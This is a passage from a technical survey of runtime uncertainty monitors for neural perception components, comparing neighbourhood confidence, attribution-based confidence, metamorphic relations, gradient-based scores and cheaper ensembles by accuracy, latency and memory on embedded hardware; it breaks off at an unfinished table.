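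Woitschek and Schneider got the best results with noise whose values were all either +1 or −1. They suggest this works because it changes every pixel by the full strength λ. They tried 2, 5, 7 and 10 neighbours and chose seven, since more neighbours mainly made the steps between scores finer. With seven neighbours, only eight scores are possible, so an engineer has little room to tune the false-alarm rate.

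The noise strength λ matters more. Very weak noise changes no labels, and very strong noise changes them even on clear images. *Consistency Calibration* (2024), which also derives confidence from agreement among predictions on altered images, reports that stronger alterations worsened both calibration and accuracy on CIFAR-10, probably because the network could no longer recognise the images.

The car maker can also count how many neighbours receive a particular label, such as "pedestrian". A high count indicates that the network came close to labelling the original input "pedestrian", even if it gave a different label.

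A stable label can still be wrong. A broken classifier that answers "stop sign" to everything would get a perfect score on every image.

### Using gradients to choose the pixels

Woitschek and Schneider compared their score with attribution-based confidence, a white-box method that also counts unchanged labels but uses the network's gradients to decide which pixels to alter. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, argue that random sampling around an image gets exponentially harder as the number of pixels grows. Most pixels barely affect the label anyway. Their method therefore computes an attribution Aⱼ for each pixel value xⱼ, which estimates how much that pixel contributed to the output, and alters pixel j with probability

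P(xⱼ) = |Aⱼ / xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ / xₖ|

The ratio Aⱼ/xⱼ approximates how sensitive the output is to pixel j. Altering a pixel means setting it to a baseline value, such as black.

In one example, a printed patch caused a network to label a sailing boat as a banana. The method made copies of the image with the highest-attribution pixels altered, and the network labeled many of these copies correctly. Similar alterations to the original photograph did not change its label.

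*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes this method as treating the network as a black box, but in practice the method needs gradients, which a sealed component does not provide.

The quality of the attributions also matters. Integrated gradients, one of the techniques Jha and colleagues use, averages gradients at many points between the baseline and the image, which takes many backward passes. Woitschek and Schneider allowed only one backward pass because they wanted a method fast enough for driving. Jha and colleagues found that plain gradients did worse than integrated gradients on unfamiliar images, so Woitschek and Schneider's comparison was with a weaker version of the white-box method.

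### Results on traffic signs

The base model was ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on 43 classes of German traffic signs. It labelled 99.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Both monitors used seven altered copies per image.

For the first test, Woitschek and Schneider generated 500 images per class that simulated different environmental conditions, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 92.9%. They discarded the answers below a confidence threshold and measured the accuracy of the rest. At high thresholds, the remaining answers were more accurate with neighbourhood confidence than with attribution-based confidence at all three noise strengths (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5), and 0.4 worked best.

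The second test used Chinese signs from classes that do not exist in the German set, so every answer was wrong and the ideal score was zero. Neighbourhood confidence performed about as well as the white-box method at a strength of 0.4 and slightly better at 0.5.

In the third test, the researchers attacked the classifier with small image changes computed to force a wrong label. Both scores fell as soon as the attacks began. With a noise strength of 0.3, neighbourhood confidence rose again as the attacks grew stronger, because a strong attack can push an image so far into the wrong region that weak noise no longer moves it back across the boundary. Stronger noise prevented this rise in confidence.

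These results suggest that a single gradient adds little when the monitor can use only seven altered copies, but they do not show that the full white-box method would add little. Woitschek and Schneider chose the strength of 0.4 by looking at results on these same test images. They present the method as needing no validation data, but a car maker would need some labeled images to choose λ for another component.

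False alarms could also be a problem. Some versions of both scores were low on most of the simulated images, although the classifier got 93% of them right, so a threshold that caught most attacks could reject many correct answers. Woitschek and Schneider report neither AUROC nor a false-alarm rate, so the number of correct answers rejected is unclear.

### When the supplier also returns probabilities

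When a closed model returns probabilities as well as labels, altered inputs can also improve its calibration. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) simulated two closed classifiers for CT scans, one for blood clots in the lungs and one for bleeding in the skull. They made 18 altered copies of each scan by applying six kinds of change, such as rotation, motion blur and noise, at three strengths each. They then combined the 18 outputs with the original one, using weights learned from labelled scans.

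The black-box method reduced the expected calibration error from 0.239 to 0.109 for clots and from 0.051 to 0.029 for bleeding. A three-member ensemble did about as well on bleeding (0.031) but much worse on clots (0.224). Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes barely changed the error.

The method did not make the classifier better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. For clots, the AUROC was 0.651 without altered scans and 0.635 with one of the learned weightings. Le and colleagues did not test whether the new probabilities ranked the classifier's errors any better, and a fallback depends mostly on that ranking. The method also requires labelled scans from the hospital, and this study used about 2,000 for each task.

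The method of combining the outputs made a large difference. Taking each class's highest probability across the copies raised the calibration error for clots to 0.336. Plain averaging can also be unreliable because, according to *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026), the average prediction on altered images can differ systematically from the prediction on the original.

### Checking a known relation

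A steering network returns an angle, so there are no labels to compare, but an engineer may know how the angle should change when the image changes. For example, mirroring the camera image left to right should make a lane-keeping network steer by the same amount in the opposite direction. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation and use it to look for faults when they do not know the correct output. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses these relations while the vehicle is driving.

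Let s be the steering output for the original image and s′ the output for its mirror image. The relation predicts s′ = −s, and the score is the distance from that prediction:

u = √((−s − s′)²) = |s + s′|

If the network outputs 0.20 for the original image and −0.18 for its mirror image, the score is 0.02. If it outputs 0.20 for both, the score is 0.40. The vehicle follows only the output for the original image.

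The other four relations require the steering to stay nearly the same when the image becomes darker, noisier or blurrier, or when its contrast changes. (The contrast relation actually sets the colour saturation of every pixel to the same value.) For each relation, MarMot combines the last ten scores, giving recent ones more weight, and raises an alarm if the result is more than 10% above the highest value from seven normal laps.

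A relation has to suit the task. The mirror relation fails for overtaking, which is usually allowed on only one side, and it assumes that the camera sits in the middle of the vehicle. A network that stores information from earlier images needs a separate memory for the altered ones, and a sealed component may offer no way to save and restore its memory. Satisfying a relation also doesn't prove that the steering is right, since a network that always steers straight ahead satisfies the mirror relation.

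### MarMot on a rover and in the simulator

Ayerdi and colleagues tested the relations on a small physical rover that follows a track marked with tape, at up to 0.4 metres a second. They made it leave the track by applying filters such as fog and blur to its images, changing its surroundings (for example with a torch or an obstacle), or giving it badly trained networks. They also reused the recordings of DAVE-2 from the ThirdEye study.

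The table gives the percentage of failures caught, with a separate figure for each of the rover's two circuits. The SelfOracle version is the variational autoencoder, the usual choice in earlier studies.

| Monitor | Rover, image filters | Rover, surroundings | Rover, faulty network | DAVE-2, weather and darkness | DAVE-2, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror relation | 35 / 65 | 44 / 56 | 100 / 100 | 54 | 43 |
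| Contrast relation | 6 / 4 | 22 / 33 | 77 / 77 | 17 | 88 |
| SelfOracle | 9 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 100 | 79 |
| Ensemble, 10 members | 31 / 37 | 11 / 11 | 53 / 33 | 26 | 22 |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 33 | 17 | 46 |

The rover results are good evidence that a monitor can detect a faulty network without access to its internals. The mirror relation caught every such failure, and its performance hardly changed when the alarm had to come four seconds early. However, it had plenty of time, because a faulty network drove for 20 to 40 seconds on average before leaving the track, and an alarm at any point in the recording counted. With image filters, the rover left the track about five to seven seconds after the filter started.

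The ensemble did much worse on faulty networks here than in the study by Grewal and colleagues. One likely reason is that Ayerdi and colleagues trained every member with the same fault as the base model, so the members could agree on a wrong angle. The studies also used different thresholds and scoring rules, so the shared fault probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The best relation depends on the vehicle. The mirror relation was clearly best on the rover, while the contrast relation caught twice as many failures of faulty DAVE-2 networks. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest using preliminary tests to narrow down the relations for each system, but these tests require examples of failures.

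On normal laps, the mirror relation raised no false alarms on the rover's first circuit and three on the second. False alarms were much more common under disturbances that the rover could handle. The relation raised an alarm in 53% of recordings in which a mildly faulty network still completed the first circuit. A higher threshold would have prevented these false alarms, because the scores separated harmful from harmless faults perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. For image filters on the same circuit, the AUROC was only 0.40, so no threshold would have worked well.

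The researchers also ran the monitors on the rover's own computer, without a GPU. At ten images a second, the limit was 100 ms per image. All the relations except added noise met that limit. The ensemble took slightly longer than 100 ms, and dropout took 175 ms. SelfOracle's simplest autoencoder needed only 11 ms, but it caught at most 6% of failures in any of the rover tests.

The relation that adds noise took 169 ms, almost as long as dropout's 175 ms, even though it needs only one extra pass. Dropout's sixteen passes took about 11 ms each, so most of the 169 ms must have gone into making the noisy image. Ayerdi and colleagues attribute the slowness to their implementation. Neighbourhood confidence also needs noise, so its speed could depend on whether the program prepares the noise patterns in advance.

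### The price of extra queries

If one forward pass takes time t, a monitor with k altered inputs takes (k + 1)t when the passes run one after another. Four altered inputs take 5t, as long as a five-member ensemble that includes the base model. Neighbourhood confidence with seven neighbours takes 8t. The single-gradient version of attribution-based confidence adds a backward pass to the pixels, for roughly 9t in all. Leaving out the gradient therefore saves little time, but it saves the memory needed to store activations for the backward pass.

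The main advantage of altered inputs over an ensemble is that they need less storage, because all the passes use the same weights. On the hypothetical device from earlier, neighbourhood confidence would take 400 ms and the mirror relation 100 ms, and both would fit in flash. The five-member ensemble would take only 250 ms but would not fit.

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) likewise groups repeated runs on altered inputs with dropout and ensembles as methods that require several evaluations. Sampling several answers from a language model also requires repeated computation. The total time may grow more slowly than the number of passes. In *TULiP* (2025), a method with ten passes took 1.7 to 3.4 times as long as a single-pass method, because the forward passes were only part of the running time.

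Woitschek and Schneider argue that neighbourhood confidence can run with no relevant delay if the device processes the original input and its neighbours as a batch, but they did not measure this. Batching helps when a single input leaves part of the processor idle. *A-GHOST* (2026), which describes a system for streaming data to GPUs, reports that larger batches spread the fixed overhead of starting each run over more inputs. Beyond a certain batch size, throughput levels off and larger batches take longer.

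Measurements on Jetson boards, small computers that NVIDIA makes for robots and cameras, show how much the benefit varies:

- A large robot-control model on a Jetson Orin took 310 ms for one item, 362 ms for five and 677 ms for twenty, according to *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026). Each added item there is another candidate sequence of actions, so altered images might cost more.
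- For a small object detector on a Jetson Orin Nano, *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that batches of 16 raised throughput by about half. A batch of 16 therefore took around 10 times as long as one image.
- On the older Jetson Nano, batches of eight raised the same detector's throughput by only 10%. Eight images took about seven times as long as one, so batching barely helped.

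Memory also limits batch size. *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026) found that large batches of images bigger than 1280 × 720 pixels could exhaust a Jetson's memory. Larger batches did not necessarily raise throughput on the board's separate deep-learning accelerator. Processing eight images at once on the hypothetical microcontroller would need 240 KB of working memory, but the device has 64 KB.

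A sealed component may also accept only one image at a time, even if its processor could handle more. If it takes 60 ms per image and the camera delivers ten images a second, there is no time for an extra query on every frame. The car maker would have to either check only some frames or install a second copy of the component.

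## Object detectors: gradients, ensembles and direct prediction

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image, such as cars and pedestrians, and gives each box a class and a confidence score. One image can contain both correct and false boxes, so a monitor has to score each box separately. This is awkward for white-box monitors, because all the boxes come from the same weights and largely the same activations. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) used the detector's gradients to give each box its own score.

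### Treating the prediction as the truth

In training, a loss L measures how far the network's output ŷ is from the true label, and the gradient of the loss shows how the weights w should change. A large gradient means that the network needs a large correction. Nobody knows the true label while the detector is in use, so the method substitutes the network's own prediction ȳ for it:

g = ∇_w L(ŷ(x, w), ȳ)

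For a classifier, ȳ is the most probable class, treated as certain. The detector YOLOv3 gives each class its own probability p, and the derivative of the class loss with respect to the logit is p − ȳ, where ȳ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. A last-layer weight that multiplies an activation a therefore has the gradient (p − ȳ) · a. For the same activation, a predicted class with a probability of 0.6 produces a gradient four times as large in magnitude as one with a probability of 0.9, so a wrong prediction made with high confidence can still produce a small gradient.

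Computing a gradient for a single detected box takes an extra step. A detector first produces thousands of raw, often overlapping boxes and keeps the best-scoring one for each object. Using the whole final list as the ground truth would give a gradient that describes the image rather than any one box. With a single box as the ground truth, the loss would penalise the network for every other object it had correctly found. Comparing the box only with itself also fails, because its position error would be zero.

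Riedlinger and colleagues compare each final box with its candidates. These are the raw boxes of the same class that the detector would discard as its duplicates, because the area they share with it is at least half of the area the two cover together. The gradient for box j is

gⱼ = ∇_w L(cand[ŷⱼ](x, w), ȳⱼ)

It is large if the candidates differ from the chosen box in position or are themselves uncertain.

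YOLOv3's loss has separate parts for the box's position, for whether it contains an object, and for the class. Computing the gradient of each part for two layers gives six gradients per box. The method summarises each gradient in six numbers, such as its length and its largest value. A small classifier built from decision trees then turns these 36 numbers into a probability that the box is correct. This classifier learns from labelled images, so the monitor needs labelled data as well as access to the weights.

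Comparing a prediction to itself is also a problem for networks that estimate distances from a single image. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) alters the image or the network's internal features to produce a second estimate, and uses that as the reference.

### Box by box or all at once

Riedlinger and colleagues count the operations for a last layer with k′ input channels, k output channels, filters of width f, and a grid of h × w positions. Up to constant factors, the counts are:

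- k·h·w + k·k′·f⁴ for the gradient of one box
- k·k′·h·w for one dropout sample, if dropout affects only this layer

A dropout sample covers every box in the image, whereas the gradient count applies to one box, so the comparison depends on the number of boxes. In an invented example, a layer has 256 input channels, 39 output channels (enough for eight classes), filters of width 1 and a 50 × 50 grid. With the constants from the *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2023), one box takes about 1.3 million operations, mostly to find its candidates, and one dropout sample takes about 50 million. The researchers scored about 150 boxes per image, which would take about 200 million operations here. That is about the same as four dropout samples, far fewer than the 30 they used for comparison.

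The gradients can still take longer to compute. Standard training software computes the gradient of one number at a time. Adding the losses of all the boxes would give only the sum of their gradients, so each box needs separate backward passes. With 150 boxes and three parts to the loss, there could be 450 passes through the last layers. Dropout samples, by contrast, all run the same forward operations, so a GPU can process them as a batch.

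Riedlinger and colleagues used standard software to compute the gradients in some experiments. For their timings, they wrote out the gradient formulas and computed the gradients for all boxes in parallel, which they describe in the supplementary material as far more efficient. The gradients still can't be computed until the forward pass has finished.

In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write that methods needing several backward passes to score individual boxes are not time-efficient. They propose a sampling method that uses the same number of samples however many boxes there are.

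### Gradients against dropout and ensembles

The 2021 experiments tested YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which were standard detectors at the time, on three image datasets. Pascal VOC and COCO contain everyday scenes with 20 and 80 kinds of object, and KITTI contains street scenes. With YOLOv3, on VOC and COCO, gradients separated correct boxes from false ones much better than the detector's own score did, but slightly less well than 30 dropout samples. On KITTI, gradients did slightly better than dropout, with an AUROC of 0.980 against 0.976.

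That version did not include deep ensembles. Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2023) added them in the conference paper of the same title, along with timings on a workstation GPU. The table gives AUROC in per cent for YOLOv3, and the time per image on KITTI.

| Monitor | VOC | COCO | KITTI | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own score | 90.7 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 23 ms |
| Gradients | 95.8 | 88.1 | 98.0 | 29 ms (last layer only) |
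| Dropout, 30 samples | 96.7 | 89.0 | 97.6 | 32 ms |
| Ensemble, 5 members | 96.9 | 89.0 | 98.0 | 109 ms |
| MetaDetect | 95.8 | 87.2 | 98.2 | – |

Gradients gave nearly the same quality as the ensemble in about a quarter of the time, although the ensemble members ran one after another. Using only the last layer for the gradients barely lowered AUROC. On KITTI, it was 98.04 with one layer and 98.19 with five.

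Dropout adds only 9 ms here because it affects only the last layer, so the 30 samples share the rest of the pass. Thirty samples may be more than necessary, since ten reached an AUROC of 97.4 on KITTI. If the added time shrinks in proportion, ten samples would be faster than gradients, though still slightly less accurate. In the driving study by Grewal and colleagues, the network had dropout layers throughout, so every sample required a complete pass.

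MetaDetect, an earlier method that two of the same researchers helped develop, computes features from the raw boxes before the detector removes duplicates, such as how widely the candidates for an object spread. It uses no gradients or activations, yet it did about as well as the gradients on YOLOv3. This makes sense because the gradient score also depends on how the candidates compare with the chosen box. MetaDetect counts as a black-box monitor if the supplier releases the raw boxes, but a sealed detector may return only the final boxes.

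Gradients clearly beat MetaDetect on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet for some image sets. With RetinaNet on VOC, for example, the AUROC was 91.6 for gradients and 89.6 for MetaDetect. The 2023 paper also tested Cascade R-CNN, a stronger detector. On COCO, the AUROC was 94.1 for the detector's own score and 94.0 for gradients alone.

Adding gradients to a classifier that combined dropout, the ensemble and MetaDetect raised its AUROC on COCO slightly, from 91.1 to 91.7, but an embedded device could hardly run all four methods.

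The improvement matters most when missing an object has serious consequences. KITTI's test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. In the 2021 experiments, when at most 50 of them could be missed, a threshold on the detector's own score left about 1,200 false boxes. Gradients or dropout reduced this to between 600 and 700. In the 2023 version, when about 100 pedestrians could be missed, gradients removed close to 100 false boxes.

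All these tests used images similar to those in training, and the tree-based classifier also learned from such images, so the scores might work poorly in fog or in another city. Riedlinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that their method needed extensive testing under such changes before use in a safety-critical system.

### Running gradients on a device

A full backward pass needs the activations of every layer, but a last-layer gradient needs only that layer's input. In the invented example, the input has 256 × 50 × 50 = 640,000 values, or 0.64 MB at one byte each. That is ten times the RAM of the hypothetical microcontroller from earlier, but a small share of a Jetson board's memory. YOLOv3 has three output branches at different resolutions, so the program would have to keep the last-layer inputs of all three until it knew which boxes to score.

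This is much less demanding than ThirdEye's attention maps, whose gradients have to travel all the way back to the pixels.

Software may be a bigger obstacle than memory. An inference engine is a program that runs a trained network efficiently on a particular chip. It may be unable to compute gradients, and it may merge layers in ways that hide the activations a monitor needs. An engineer who relies on automatic gradients would then have to install training software on the device, which takes up memory and may run the base model more slowly.

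An engine without a backward pass could still run the monitor by using the explicit formulas, if it can return the last layer's input and supports the required operations. The last-layer gradient is a product of output errors and activations, which Riedlinger and colleagues computed with ordinary convolutions. Going back one more layer requires one more transposed convolution, an operation that many networks already use in their forward pass. The engineer would have to write the formulas by hand for each different loss.

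### Several sets of boxes from one pass

Some newer detectors can provide a measure of ensemble disagreement without running the whole network several times. DETR (Detection Transformer) has an encoder that turns the image into features and a decoder that searches those features for objects. The decoder starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. The queries exchange information, which helps prevent duplicate detections, and each then produces one possible box.

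A training method called Group DETR speeds up learning by using several groups of queries, each of which learns to find all the objects. After training, engineers normally keep one group and throw the rest away. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, keep all of them. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the encoder once.
2. Send five groups of queries through the decoder together, while preventing queries in different groups from exchanging information.
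3. Gather overlapping boxes of the same class from the five resulting lists into clusters.
4. Average the boxes in each cluster, giving more weight to confident ones, and use their spread as the uncertainty in position and size.

The confidence of a cluster is the highest confidence among its boxes, multiplied by the share of groups that found the object:

c = max(cᵢ) · min(n, G) / G

where n is the number of boxes in the cluster and G is the number of groups. If three of five groups find a cyclist, with a highest confidence of 0.9, the final confidence is 0.54.

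Yang and colleagues compared this with dropout and a five-member ensemble on three image datasets. The table shows the results on Cityscapes, a set of urban street photographs. Detection accuracy is mean average precision, the usual measure for detectors. Probabilistic detection quality (PDQ) rewards correct boxes with realistic uncertainty about their class and position. Higher is better for both.

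| Method | Accuracy | PDQ | Calibration error | Decoder time | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 37.8 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| Dropout | 38.5 | 18.9 | 10.9 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Ensemble, 5 members | 38.8 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| GroupEnsemble | 38.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 39.2 | 21.4 | 10.4 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

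GroupEnsemble alone did no better than dropout on PDQ on any of the three datasets, and took the same time. Yang and colleagues had also sped up dropout by sending five copies of one query group through the decoder together. Most of the speed advantage over the ensemble therefore comes from parallel processing, which dropout can use just as well. Combining GroupEnsemble with dropout gave the best PDQ on Cityscapes and on a foggy version of it, and matched the ensemble on COCO.

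The ensemble had the lowest calibration error on all three sets. In fog, its error was 12.1, compared with 14.4 for GroupEnsemble and 17.1 for the single detector.

The times cover only the decoder, on a workstation GPU. Every method ran the encoder once, so including it would reduce the relative differences. A smaller processor could increase them, because it might have to process the five groups partly in sequence. On the workstation GPU, going from five groups to nine raised the decoder time from 18.4 to 26.6 ms but PDQ only from 18.8 to 19.7.

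Yang and colleagues call the memory use of deep ensembles impractical, but the members of their own ensemble share one encoder, so it needs about twice the weights of a single detector instead of five times. At four bytes per weight, that is about 357 MB, compared with 174 MB for GroupEnsemble. They report neither working memory nor AUROC. Without AUROC, it is hard to tell how well any of these methods would pick out false boxes for a fallback.

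An existing DETR detector can use GroupEnsemble only if it was trained with Group DETR and the extra queries were kept.

### Plain confidence on YOLO11n

YOLO11n is a much smaller detector, designed for fast processing. A small project supported by the Austrian funding programme netidee compared four monitors on it (*Final Evaluation and Conclusion*, netidee, 2025). Plain confidence measures uncertainty as one minus the highest class confidence. The ensemble copies only part of the network, and dropout samples the network several times.

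The fourth monitor uses evidential prediction, in which the network learns to output its own uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of one set of class probabilities, an evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible sets. In the common form, it gives each of K classes a number αₖ of at least 1, which grows with the evidence for that class. Then

S = α₁ + … + α_K
pₖ = αₖ / S
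uncertainty = K / S

Suppose there are two classes. With α = (1, 1), both probabilities are 50% and the uncertainty is 1, because there is no evidence for either class. With α = (50, 50), the probabilities are the same but the uncertainty is only 0.02, because there is plenty of evidence and it is evenly split. The method can therefore distinguish model uncertainty from data uncertainty without comparing several networks. But the network has to learn how much evidence to output, and training on familiar images does not guarantee that it will output little for unfamiliar ones.

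The project trained the detectors mostly on clear-weather street scenes and tested them on images with fog, rain or different surroundings. The table gives the speeds in frames per second.

| Monitor | A100 data-centre GPU | Server processor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | about 750 | 21 |
| Evidential prediction | slightly lower | 19 |
| Ensemble | under 600 | 16 |
| Dropout | about 200 | under 7 |

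Plain confidence was also the best at separating correct detections from false ones. Evidential prediction came close, while the ensemble and dropout did much worse. Detection accuracy was nearly the same for all four.

This is weak evidence against ensembles in general. The results come from a project blog, and they changed over time. Dropout had still performed well in netidee's *Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches* (2025), published two months earlier. Neither processor resembles an embedded board, although the project was aimed at such devices.

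The choice of score may explain part of the result. In the earlier post, the ensemble and dropout both used entropy to measure uncertainty. The project also tested entropy on the ordinary detector's class scores, without repeated passes, and it did significantly worse than the highest confidence. Riedlinger and colleagues found the same on COCO, where the AUROC was 76.5 for entropy and 83.0 for YOLOv3's own score. Their dropout and ensemble monitors avoided this problem by using a trained classifier that took the spread of every output, including the box's position, as input. An ensemble of YOLO11n heads might do better with such a classifier, but training it would require labelled images, and it would have to work in fog and rain that were absent from its training data.

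## Making ensembles cheaper

A five-member ensemble needs five times the storage and arithmetic of one network, while softmax confidence needs almost no extra. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) tested how much the extra networks help. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and European traffic signs, and compared softmax scores, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on ordinary and corrupted test images.

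All the monitors got their thresholds from ordinary images, for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The main measure combines the accuracy A on the accepted inputs with the share Δ of inputs accepted:

S₁ = 2AΔ / (A + Δ)

Weiss and Tonella ranked eleven combinations of monitor and score by S₁. The table gives the average ranks of four of them, where 1 is best.

| Monitor and score | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs | All three |
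|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 3.3 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Dropout, average probability | 5.3 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Ensemble, average probability | 7.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Ensemble, share of dissenting members | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

All four ensemble scores ranked above all the softmax scores on the photographs, but softmax confidence ranked above every ensemble score on digits and traffic signs. Weiss and Tonella conclude that ensembles are the best monitors overall, but only one ensemble score, the share of dissenting members, had a better overall rank than softmax confidence. That score can take only a few values in a small ensemble, so an engineer needs many members to set the threshold precisely.

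The differences behind these ranks were also small. On ordinary photographs, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, S₁ was about 0.88 for the ensembles and 0.85 for softmax confidence. Some of that gain came from more accurate classification rather than better monitoring, since averaging the members' outputs raised the classifier's accuracy from 82% to 86%.

S₁ can also penalise a monitor for being cautious. On corrupted digits, the single network got only 74% right. At the 10% setting, softmax confidence accepted 48% of the images, with 96% accuracy on those, while an ensemble scored by mutual information accepted 42%, with 98% accuracy. The ensemble's S₁ was lower (0.59 against 0.64), but a car maker might well prefer it because it let through roughly half as many errors.

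About 20 members gave nearly the full benefit, but that is still far too many copies for most small devices. Weiss and Tonella suggest softmax confidence as a compromise where computing resources are very limited. Another option is to make the members share most of their weights.

### Three ways to share weights

*BatchEnsemble* (2020) keeps one full set of weights and gives each member a small set of correction factors. Take a layer whose weight matrix W turns n inputs into n outputs. Member m has a list of n factors for the inputs, rₘ, and another for the outputs, sₘ. Its weights are

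Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The program never has to build this matrix. It multiplies the inputs by rₘ, applies W, and multiplies the results by sₘ.

The layer therefore stores n² + 2nM numbers for M members, instead of Mn². With 256 inputs, 256 outputs and four members, that is 67,584 numbers instead of 262,144, only 3% more than for a single network.

The arithmetic hardly shrinks. Each member multiplies W by different inputs, so the layer needs about M(n² + 2n) multiplications. *BatchEnsemble* claims to remove both the memory and computation bottlenecks of ensembles, but the computation claim is true only if the processor can handle all M versions of the input as a batch without slowing down much.

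Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori (2024), in *Tiny Deep Ensemble*, duplicate only the normalisation layers. These layers keep activations in a convenient range by computing

ȳ = γ (y − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. Each member has its own γ and β. With batch normalisation, a common variant, it also has its own stored mean and variance.

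In ResNet-32, a small image classifier, ordinary weights and biases make up about 99% of the parameters. An ensemble of M members that share them needs roughly 0.99 + 0.01M times the storage of one network, or 1.03 times for four members. An engineer can also create the members from an existing network by freezing its weights and training a new set of normalisation layers for each member.

Ahmed and colleagues' method makes a single pass by copying the input M times and processing the copies as a batch. This takes M times the arithmetic, although they write that the method is as fast as a single network because it needs no additional computation. A GPU, an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) or a TPU (a processor designed for neural networks) may have enough idle capacity to do the extra arithmetic without taking longer. On the Jetson Nano, where a batch of eight images took about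 seven times as long as one, the single pass would save little time over M separate passes. For hardware that cannot process batches, Ahmed and colleagues describe a version that makes M passes in sequence.

Many inference engines merge each normalisation layer into the weights of the layer before it. That would give every member its own full set of weights again, so the engineer would have to turn the merging off.

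Packed-Ensembles, which Laurent, Lafage and others introduced in 2023, share no weights between members. Instead, the method makes each member smaller and puts all of them inside one network. It widens the original network by a factor α and splits each layer into M groups that do not exchange information. Each member then has α/M times the original width. Since the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, the total storage and arithmetic are roughly

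M × (α/M)² = α²/M

times those of one network. With four members, α = 2 costs about as much as a single network, α = 3 costs 2.25 times as much, and α = 4 costs as much as a full ensemble.

At α = 2, four half-width members together take about as much arithmetic as one full-width network, so the saving remains even if they run one after another. A GPU can run them together as grouped convolutions, which keep the members separate within one operation. However, each member has only a quarter of the full network's weights and may be too small for the task.

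The table applies these counts to a four-member ensemble on the hypothetical microcontroller from earlier, which has 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of RAM.

| Method | Weights and arithmetic, relative to one network | Flash | Time, in sequence | Working memory, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | M and M | 400 KB | 200 ms | 120 KB |
| BatchEnsemble | slightly over 1, slightly over M | about 103 KB | just over 200 ms | about 120 KB |
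| Tiny-Deep Ensemble | slightly over 1, M | about 103 KB | 200 ms | 120 KB |
| Packed-Ensembles, α = 2 | α²/M and α²/M | about 100 KB | about 50 ms | about 60 KB |

All three methods fit in flash. Only Packed-Ensembles could run all the members at once in the available RAM, and only it would save time on a single core. All three are still white-box methods.

A simpler approach is to copy only the last layers and share the rest among the members, much as GroupEnsemble shares one encoder among its groups of queries. The memory saved depends on the network. Ahmed and colleagues found that the last two convolutional layers and the classifier held about 75% of ResNet-32's parameters, so copying only these layers saved relatively little memory.

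### Do the cheaper members still disagree?

An ensemble is useful as a monitor only if its members make different mistakes. Members with the same weights may be too similar.

Ahmed and colleagues found that going from one ensemble member to fifteen left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged for all five networks they tested. On CIFAR-100, it raised one network's accuracy from 73.9% to 74.7% but lowered another's from 76.4% to 75.2%. Full ensembles usually gain more than this from averaging, which suggests that the members' errors overlapped heavily.

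Ahmed and colleagues also tested Tiny-Deep Ensemble on ten regression datasets, where the network predicts a number. Its typical error was equal to or lower than the full ensemble's on eight of them, but its negative log-likelihood was worse on all ten. This measure is high when the true value was improbable under the predicted distribution, so it reflects the quality of the uncertainty as well as the prediction. On a dataset about protein structure, it was 5.05 for Tiny-Deep Ensemble and 2.83 for the full ensemble. Ahmed and colleagues describe their method as slightly worse on some datasets, which seems to understate the difference. They attribute the result to having trained the method to minimise prediction error rather than negative log-likelihood.

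Their main evidence for better monitoring is that entropy rose by a larger percentage on unfamiliar images than it did with a full ensemble, dropout or BatchEnsemble. That percentage depends heavily on how low entropy was on familiar images. Unlike AUROC, it does not measure how well an entropy threshold would separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader comparison that covers the other two methods. Torch-Uncertainty is a software library for training and testing networks that estimate uncertainty. Some of its developers also invented Packed-Ensembles, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against that method.

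One of their benchmarks is classifying time series, such as sensor readings. The ensembles have four members, and Packed-Ensembles use α = 2. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, calibration error and the false-positive rate for out-of-distribution detection at 95% recall, all in per cent. The last row instead gives the number of operations relative to a single network.

| Dataset | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Packed-Ensembles | Full ensemble |
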